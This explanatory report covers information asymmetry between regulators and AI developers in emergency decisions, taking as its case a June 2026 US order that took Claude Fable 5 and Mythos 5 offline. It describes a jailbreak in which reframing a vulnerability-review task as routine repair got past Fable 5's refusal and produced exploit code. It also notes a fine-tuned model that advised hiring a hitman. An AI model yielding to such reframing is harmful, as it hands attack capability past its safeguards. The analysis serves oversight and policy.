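# Information asymmetry between regulators and AI developers in emergency technical decisions

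## Who knows what when a government orders an AI model restricted

When a government orders an AI model restricted in a hurry, the company that built it holds most of the technical facts. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). An official drafting such an order would want to know how much the model helps an attacker, how easily people get around its protections, who depends on it and where the copies are. The company's engineers can look much of this up, but the official mostly has to ask the company, which stands to lose revenue if its answers sound bad. Economists call this *information asymmetry*, meaning that one party to a decision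 knows relevant facts that the other does not.

An *emergency order* is a binding government instruction to restrict, suspend or withdraw an AI system faster than ordinary procedure allows. It applies to the *developer*, the company that trains a model and usually also runs it for customers. In training, a computer works through data by trial and error until it finds mathematical operations that perform the task, as Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. The numbers that training produces are the *model weights*, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Running a model to produce outputs is called *inference*. For most *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, inference happens on servers that the developer controls.

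*Safeguards* are measures to prevent people from misusing a model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful tasks, while a narrow one works on only a few. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users can still sometimes get harmful outputs just by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. *Telemetry* is the data that a system automatically records about its operation, including usage logs that show who asked the model for what.

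### Four decisions and the facts behind them

The official has to settle whether to act, what to order, whether the developer has obeyed, and when to lift the order.

| Decision | Facts that bear on it | Who normally holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to act | What the model can do in the wrong hands; safety test results; strength of the safeguards; signs of misuse in the usage logs | The developer; outside testers for some results; government for intelligence on likely attackers |
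| What to order | Which version, feature or group of users carries the danger; whether a narrower fix would work; which customers depend on the model | The developer; customers, for how badly a shutdown would hurt them |
| Whether the developer has obeyed | Whether inference has stopped; where all copies of the weights are; whether staff still use the model internally | The developer; cloud companies, for the servers they rent out |
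| When to lift the order | Whether the fix works; whether new jailbreaks get past it; what else the developer has changed | The developer, until somebody else tests the repaired model |

The developer has much more information than this. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what companies could report to government, including the code and data behind each safety evaluation, records of incidents and near misses, usage statistics, and cases in which internal review procedures failed or nobody followed them. The near misses might be more useful than anything in a published safety document to an official deciding whether a reported jailbreak is an isolated case or part of a pattern.

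An agency that lacks facts about a model tends towards all-or-nothing orders. If nobody outside the company can tell which feature or group of users poses the danger, the agency can only switch everything off or leave everything on. The developer may well offer a narrower fix, and it may be right, but the agency then has to judge a technical proposal from the party that most wants to avoid a shutdown.

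Compliance can also be hard to verify. Anyone can check that a public website has stopped responding, but deletion is harder to check. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how courts and agencies can halt AI systems, points out that an outsider cannot readily confirm that a company has deleted a model, because the weights are files that can be copied quickly and further training can make a descendant of the model hard to recognise. It concludes that a deletion order is only as strong as someone's ability to check compliance independently.

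### Why the agency lacks these facts

Researchers worried about this before the first emergency. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected, and they called for registration and reporting duties to give regulators "visibility". In July of that year, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry. Developers of models above a threshold just beyond GPT-4, then the largest available, would confidentially tell the government each model's size, training data and known risks, and which tests they had run. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could stop a model's commercial use by suspending its registration.

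The US government began to collect some of this information. A 2023 executive order required companies to report who held the weights of their most powerful models and the results of *red-teaming*, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identifies the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the President obtain information by regulation or subpoena, as the likely legal basis. A later administration rescinded the order.

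Regulators still mostly lack standing access to developers' information. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how US and EU rules apply to models that companies use in-house. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to file confidential summaries of risk, but not the evaluation data behind them, and neither law provides for an independent check. Developers have 15 days to report an incident under the Californian law and 72 hours under New York's, and both deadlines are too long for an official who has to decide the same day. A proposed federal bill would let regulators request code, data and weights, but they would already have to know which company to investigate. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because regulators need information to begin oversight that they could compel only through oversight. They contrast it with nuclear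 plants, where government inspectors work on site with real-time monitoring data, and with drug trials, where companies submit protocols before and during testing.

Trade secrecy makes the information gap between regulators and developers wider for AI than for most products. Hadfield notes that a regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart, and predict from public science how it will behave. Patents also require inventors to publish how their inventions work. But trade secret law and confidentiality agreements protect the most advanced AI models, and academic or government laboratories cannot reproduce them.

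Even with access, governments would need people who can use it. Kolt and colleagues say that receiving such information requires a new government "muscle" that combines security, technical competence, legal authority and independence, and they expect it to take considerable time and talent to build. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes regulators today as relying on *interactional expertise*, a term from the sociology of science, meaning that they know enough to hold a credible conversation with developers but not enough to build the systems. That may be enough for a consultation that runs for months, but it is much less useful to an official who is told at short notice that a jailbreak is narrow and has to decide whether to believe it.

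Even an agency with access to the files and experts on hand would have poor tools for assessing a model. *The Closing Window* (2026) observes that benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, often miss important capabilities, and that benchmark scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses.

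### Facts the developer withholds and facts nobody has

Poor measurement and secrecy require different remedies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* distinguishes proprietary secrecy, which disclosure can in principle remove, from the gap between what systems can do and what their overseers can understand, which disclosure alone cannot close. A government can demand a red-team report that shows a company's classifiers failing, but it cannot obtain an account of what the model is capable of if no one has worked that out.

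Developers sometimes have good reason to withhold technical details. A detailed description of a classifier helps people trying to evade it, and participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted developers to share general insights widely but reserve details for trusted technical bodies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may also hesitate to release information about their safety measures when it points to weak internal practice. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these reasons is behind a decision to withhold.

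Sometimes nobody has the relevant facts. Hadfield gives the example of a publicly available model that researchers trained further on examples of insecure computer code. The model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also began advising users who were unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman. No developer could have reported that behaviour in advance, because no one had predicted it.

Some facts fall between these two classes because the developer could find them out but has chosen not to. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* raises the worry that a duty to publish might discourage companies from scrutinising themselves closely, since they must reveal whatever they find. The workshop participants suggested safe harbours, meaning legal protection for those who report, for a similar reason. A stricter duty to hand over results makes a company share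 more of what it knows, but may also lead it to investigate less. Requiring companies to run specified tests avoids this problem, but only for dangers that somebody anticipated.

### What the developer's word is worth

An agency needs the developer's account because nobody else can say on the first day which version is running, who has access or where the backups are. But the account may prove little. Game theorists use the term *cheap talk* for communication that is "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable" (Farrell, 1987, *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*). A developer's assurance over the phone that "our safeguards are robust" is close to cheap talk when the official has no way to check it.

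Cheap talk, meaning nonbinding claims that the listener cannot verify, can still carry information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a better-informed sender whose message leads a receiver to act, and showed that in equilibrium the sender reports only a range containing the true value. How much the receiver learns depends on how far their interests diverge. A government therefore has more reason to believe a developer whose weights have just been stolen, since the two want much the same thing, than one that stands to lose its best product. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that such talk generally works and the view that nobody should ever believe it.

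An invented example puts numbers on this. Suppose the agency thinks a model dangerous with probability 10%. The developer would say "safe" 95% of the time if the model were dangerous, and always if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of danger after hearing "safe" is

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90) ≈ 9.5%.

Now suppose there are 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, and an independent test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

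| What the agency learns | Cases with that signal | Dangerous among them | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| The developer says "safe" | 995 | 95 | 9.5% |
| The independent test is clean | 830 | 20 | 2.4% |
| The independent test raises an alarm | 170 | 80 | 47% |

The developer's assurance that its model is safe barely changes the agency's estimate of the danger, because the developer would say nearly the same thing if the model were dangerous. This is true even if the developer isn't malicious. An admission of danger would be conclusive here, since no developer with a safe model makes one.

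The test is far from perfect. Even after an alarm, the model is slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous, so whether to act depends on the stakes. Suppose an order prevents a loss L if the model is dangerous and causes a needless loss C if it is safe. Acting is then better on average when L/C exceeds the odds that the model is safe. Those odds are about 9.5 to 1 after the developer says "safe", close to the agency's initial 9 to 1. They are about 40 to 1 after a clean test and barely more than 1 to 1 after an alarm. A test result may therefore give the agency a reason to change its mind, while the developer's word alone leaves it relying on its initial hunch.

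### When silence gives bad news away

A regulator may learn more if the developer can prove what it says. Sanford Grossman's 1981 paper on warranties and product quality and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, published the same year, independently showed that when a seller can withhold a fact but cannot lie about it, buyers can in theory learn everything without a law forcing disclosure.

Suppose each developer has a verified safety grade from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest and all grades equally likely, and can publish it or stay silent. If the public took silence to mean an average grade of 3, developers with a 4 or 5 would do better to publish. Silence would then imply a grade of 1, 2 or 3, an average of 2, so developers with a 3 would publish too. That would lower the average for silent developers to 1.5, so those with a 2 would also publish. Only developers with a 1 would gain nothing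 by publishing, so the public could infer that any silent developer had a 1. Economists call this *unravelling*. An agency that could count on it would ask for the test results and treat a refusal as evidence of the lowest grade.

A government can rarely count on this result. Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) state the two assumptions behind it: the sender always has the information and the audience knows this, and disclosure costs nothing. Both look doubtful in an AI emergency. If, with the same five grades, the developer has run no test half the time, some silent developers have nothing to hide, and the average grade among silent developers is about 2.6. Developers with a 1 or a 2 therefore do better by keeping quiet. They can say they have not evaluated the model, and because that is so often true, nobody can tell them from developers that never ran the test.

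Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, fold both assumptions into one model. The sender has a fact worth *x* and faces a cost of disclosure *c* that only the sender knows. It discloses if *x − c* is at least *P*, the value the audience puts on silence, and *P* must equal the average *x* of those who stay silent:

P = E[x | x < P + c].

A sender with no information is one whose *c* is infinite. In the model, unravelling can still happen when disclosure is costly, especially where very bad outcomes are common, because silence then looks so bad that even a mediocre sender will disclose despite the cost. That might give some comfort in a field where bad outcomes could be catastrophic, but it depends on an audience that draws the right conclusion from silence.

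People seem to be rather bad at inferring what others are withholding. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested almost exactly the five-grade game in a laboratory. In each round, a computer drew a number from 1 to 5, the sender either reported it truthfully or withheld it, and the receiver guessed it. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and senders earned more when the guesses were high. Over 45 rounds, with players swapping roles at random, many receivers kept guessing far above the true average of the withheld numbers, and senders exploited this. It helped to tell receivers how often senders disclosed each number, but not to tell them the average of the disclosed numbers. Career regulators are presumably more suspicious than laboratory subjects. However, the experimenters deliberately gave players no feedback after each round, and an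 agency handling its first or second AI emergency has also had hardly any.

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes that suppliers of AI products can highlight favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks.

### Penalties, reputation and the example of cars

There is still a respectable case for *self-certification*, which means accepting a company's own statement that it has complied as sufficient proof. Its defenders argue that fines and the loss of reputation deter false statements. In the invented example, a deterrent that cut the false "safe" rate from 95% to 20% would leave a 2.2% chance of danger after a "safe", slightly better than the clean independent test. The agency would also have its answer in an hour.

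*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender who can lie but incurs a penalty that rises ever more steeply with the size of the lie. A factor *k* sets how severe the penalty is. At *k* = 0 the model reduces to cheap talk, and as *k* grows without limit the sender comes close to telling the truth. In between, nearly every sender exaggerates, and the receiver expects this and discounts the claims. The most favorable claims are the least informative, because senders of different quality all make them. A developer's claim to have the "strongest safeguards in the industry" is probably of this kind.

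Penalties help, but they have two limits. First, Kartik's model assumes that the receiver knows *k*, whereas in a new kind of emergency nobody has a good idea how much a false assurance will hurt the developer. Second, penalties only discourage lying, so they don't help when the developer is mistaken. If an honest developer overlooks 40 of the 100 dangerous models in the example, a model it calls safe still has a 4.3% chance of being dangerous, however large the fine.

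Car safety is the usual model for self-certification. Under the U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020), the manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets federal standards, and it may not do so if reasonable care would have shown the certificate to be false or misleading. The government does not approve vehicles before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, says in its *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* that self-certification saves the cost and time of lengthy mandated testing. The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers, calls the system "trust-but verify" and adds that it gives companies a reason to build in a margin above the standard.

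Verification matters a great deal. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the regulator has run a testing programme since 1968. Each year it buys new cars from ordinary dealerships, so that it gets what a customer would get, and sends them to independent laboratories. NHTSA calls the programme a strong incentive for manufacturers to keep up their quality control. But in an audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that NHTSA's compliance office had no documented standard procedures or training for reviewing the laboratories' reports (Department of Transportation OIG, 2021).

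An AI regulator could copy part of this by taking out an ordinary subscription and attacking the public version of a model, much as NHTSA buys cars from dealers and crashes them. It could not buy a list of where the weights are stored, or the "helpful-only" versions that Kwon and Casper describe, which comply with any request and which companies often use for their own research. Car testing also relies on step-by-step procedures, and a failed test opens an investigation in which the manufacturer may examine the failed vehicle and question the laboratory's staff. An emergency leaves no time for such an investigation, and most dangerous AI capabilities have no agreed test procedure yet. *The Law of Stop* suggests that an agency may develop the capacity to verify through continuing supervision, which would have to start long before the agency has an order to enforce.

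## The June 2026 US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and by the night of June 12 both were offline. They are the same underlying model with different levels of protection. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. Fable 5 was the public version, with classifiers and other safeguards meant to prevent users from accessing those abilities.

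In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups helped attack its safeguards for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A similar source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* said only that the government did not object. Most of the times given below also come from Axios.

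| Date and time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11, evening | Amazon calls officials to report a jailbreak of Fable 5; at least five other companies call that evening or the next morning |
| June 12, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| June 12, 1pm | Officials phone and give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source |
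| June 12, 5:21pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| June 12, about 10pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| June 26 | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The 90-minute figure comes from the phone call. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, attributes it to the written order, but the letter came more than four hours after the call and took effect immediately.

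### An export licence used as an off switch

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere, use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the text.

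Export lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office within Commerce, can privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The duty starts immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

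Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers Lutnick relied on. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that carry an unacceptable risk of ending up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a *deemed export*). The order therefore covered people inside the United States, such as a Canadian in Chicago and some of Anthropic's own engineers.

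The order also shut out Americans, because Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address gives a rough idea of where a user is, but it can't show whether somebody in Chicago holds a US passport. Anthropic could be sure of excluding every foreigner only by cutting off all users.

It is doubtful that Commerce had the power to do this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might have wanted to control. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt, so a control on them would reach only foreign staff. Dangerous outputs might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use a regulated item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Access to the running model is the hardest to fit,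 since export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of American software. Rozenshtein still called the legal authority plausible, though he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He argued that a ban on all access would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Lutnick's letter targeted the models themselves, but a person who types a prompt sees only the answer, not the weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy from enough answers, a practice known as distillation. But the regulations already exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that three BIS advisory opinions,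 from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote access to cloud software as outside the rules, and that Congress was considering a bill to cover it. The law firm thinks there was a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do, but it found no precedent for responding with a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer and litigation-software startup with staff in Canada, took these arguments to court on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

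Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls the government's case persuasive: if officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop the export first and debate the technical merits later. But the procedure did not require anyone to hold that debate. Whether a model might be diverted to foreign spies is a judgement about who might get hold of it, so Lutnick could make that judgement, and withdraw it, without recording in writing what the jailbreak did.

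### What each side says happened

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the administration's version on X on June 13. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. When Amodei declined, they "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks said the ban should end once Anthropic had patched the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would not have been imposed if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

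Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the letter contained no specifics and that the government had given it "only verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The company had found a report that it believed to be the source of the concern. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a person close to the company said that the first call contained no details, just the demand to pull Fable 5, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei could be reached. An official told Fox Business that the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat. The person close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

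These versions conflict less than they seem to. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Amodei refused to withdraw the models voluntarily because he thought a narrow jailbreak didn't justify it. Anthropic's side denies refusing a fix, which is consistent with that report. Anthropic announced the eventual fix, a retrained classifier, 18 days later, and nobody could have produced one in 90 minutes. So on the afternoon of June 12, the only way to comply with "fix it or take it down" was to withdraw the models.

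Hostility between Anthropic and the government made each less willing to trust what the other said. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put the company on a national security blacklist. Sacks denied that the export order was connected to this dispute, but Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. An official told Fox Business that the exchanges over Fable had themselves created a lack of trust.

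The government may also have had a reason it did not share with Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never raised this in the conversations about the jailbreak. If the report is right, Anthropic spent the day answering a question about Fable's classifiers while officials were also worried about who had access to Mythos.

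### What the jailbreak gave an attacker

The best outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who built Microsoft's first programme for paying people who report software flaws. Anthropic sent her the Amazon report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers asked three Claude models to review code for security problems, using open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. When Fable 5 refused, the researchers described the task as routine repair work, and after several manual steps they had scripts for testing the repairs. She thought the work was what defenders do every day and "should never have triggered an export control".

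Moussouris is a strong witness but not a neutral one. She had read the report, she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter on the same side. She said the colleagues who signed had not read the report, so their signatures are better evidence of what models of this class can generally do than of what this jailbreak did.

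In its June 12 statement, Anthropic mentioned only that the technique had identified some minor, previously known vulnerabilities. In its June 30 post, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one. That code may be what Moussouris describes as test scripts, since a script that checks a repair often has to try the attack. Still, Anthropic's first public account omitted the working exploit code, the detail most likely to alarm an official.

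Anthropic then ran the report's tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing that wasn't already available by subscription. Officials had described something far worse to Fox Business, a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos, but they have not published evidence for that description.

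The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic. That figure covers only the one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block others. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block this behaviour would make the model worse for defenders. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. The new classifier therefore seems to have done more to settle the dispute than to hinder attackers.

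Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI, tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This verdict comes from Anthropic, not from a published CAISI report. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, which is more than Anthropic claimed. Lutnick attributed the lifting of the restrictions to a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

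Anthropic's sentence about CAISI deserves more trust than ordinary marketing, because Anthropic would have been foolish to misquote the department that had just let it back on the market. But the sentence gives only a description, with no count of attacks tried or failed. If CAISI really thought the *old* safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the government's own testers held a view on the main question that is hard to reconcile with the order.

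### Deciding to act and choosing what to order

On June 12, the relevant information was split among Amazon, the government and Anthropic, so the usual picture of a developer who knows everything and an official who knows nothing fits only partly. Amazon had the finding. The government had Amazon's warning and whatever its intelligence agencies knew about foreign access. Anthropic had its own test records and about three days of customer data to search for misuse, but it was guessing which report had caused the alarm.

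Officials had decent reasons to take Amazon's warning seriously. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so a warning that could hurt Anthropic could also hurt Amazon. The danger was also plausible. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people could easily jailbreak Fable's safeguards, the model might pose the kind of foreseeable national security risk that would prompt government intervention with other technologies.

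Officials most needed to know whether other models could do the same thing. Anyone with the Amazon report and ordinary subscriptions to a few rival models could have checked this without private information from Anthropic. Anthropic said on the first evening that GPT-5.5 could match the result. A few government engineers might have confirmed or refuted that claim over a weekend, perhaps even an afternoon.

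It is unclear whether anyone in government tried to check the Amazon report before the letter went out. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and needed none. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but "is informed" letters don't need their approval. Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI, another part of Commerce, does that work (S&P Global, 2026). He did not say that CAISI had examined the Amazon report by June 12. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members had asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and the names of those who took part, and had asked whether the capability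 was unique to these models.

An administration official told Axios that Anthropic was singled out because other models did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. This reason concerns the underlying model's abilities. The jailbreak mattered only if it released those abilities through Fable, and the official did not say in that answer whether it had.

The choice of export law largely determined the order's terms. Export law distinguishes people by nationality, so the letter did too, although nobody had suggested that Anthropic's foreign employees were the danger. Anthropic knew that it couldn't separate its users by nationality. It is less clear whether officials knew this, but the order led to the complete withdrawal they had demanded at 1pm. The order also covered Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use and whose safeguards were not the ones Amazon had reported bypassing. It also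 barred Anthropic's foreign staff from accessing the models, which Rozenshtein warned might exclude some of the people needed for the repair.

Customers knew what harm a shutdown would cause, but nobody seems to have asked them. Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Maldonado writes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that British lawmakers pointed out that Fable 5's users at the time included hospitals, businesses and researchers.

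### Checking compliance and lifting the order

The public part of compliance was easy to check. Users noticed that Fable 5 was gone, and any official with an account could have confirmed it. But the letter also applied inside the company, to foreign employees and to the models themselves. Only Anthropic could say whether a foreign engineer still had a working copy that night, or what had happened to Mythos 5 at each partner. The published accounts mention the threat of prosecution but no inspection. That threat was probably enough for a company about to sell shares to the public, though it would have been weaker against a developer with less to lose.

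Lifting the order went worse, because no one outside the negotiations knew what conditions Anthropic had to meet. White House officials first told WIRED that the models could return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the guardrails on any of its frontier models, as Lau and colleagues recount. No developer can guarantee that. In the same month, Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt, according to Resilient Cyber. The institute is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so someone in that department knew the first condition was impossible to meet.

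Daily meetings led to a partial restoration of access, which the first phone calls had not achieved. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place to release Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the original concerns.

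The June 30 letter ended the controls in return for three commitments. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks itself, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. In its own post, Anthropic also promised government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power and staff for joint research.

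Some of these promises would narrow the information gap in a future emergency, because officials who already had the model and a team of Anthropic's engineers working with them could test a reported jailbreak themselves. But the promises bind only one company, and Spencer Fane points out that their exact terms are undisclosed. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic falls short. The letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. According to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), he said in September, "They've done what we asked," and that the administration now trusted the company. Other developers can learn little from those remarks about what would satisfy him.

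Commerce could have made the test public. Just Security suggested guidance on the nature of the threat and how to remove it. Mayer Brown pointed to an existing holding category in the export rules where BIS could list the technical parameters that concern it, so every developer would know the threshold.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that "narrow" and "serious" had no agreed meaning. After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times worse than the last. Assessors score a jailbreak on four things:

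- *Capability gain*: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- *Breadth*: how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- *Ease of weaponisation*: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to an initial level. Assessors may raise that level, for instance if no quick repair exists, but may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0 overall.

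Anthropic illustrates that rule with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used software. A jailbroken model that found it at the time, when no other tool could, would score high. A model that behaves the same way today scores zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

Applying the scale to Fable 5 narrows the dispute to how much capability the Amazon jailbreak adds. Based on Anthropic's test results, it adds none and scores 0. If it exposes the full capabilities of Mythos, as the officials described, it would score near the top for capability gain. Both sides could settle the question by running the same tasks on other models, which would be better than trading descriptions over the phone.

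The scale is less useful if the developer does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, welcome the draft but note that companies now grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished rules, and have an incentive to underrate them because they like to advertise their models' resistance to attack. The ban on lowering a score doesn't solve this, since the developer can underrate the capability gain in its first assessment. Resilient Cyber has a similar concern about companies owning the standard used to rate their models, and would prefer to move it to an independent body such as OWASP, a software-security organisation.

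A second warning comes from software security, where the industry has rated flaws from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for nearly two decades. US agencies used those scores to set repair deadlines. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing what to fix by severity score alone was no better than choosing at random, because the score leaves out whether anybody is exploiting the flaw and what it exposes. The government no longer bases its deadlines on the scores. The jailbreak scale has the same gap, since it could give the same number to a jailbroken customer-service chatbot and a jailbroken agent with control of a company's servers. The draft also doesn't settle at what level a government should step in, which is what an official deciding in an emergency would most want to know.

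### Time to fix the flaw

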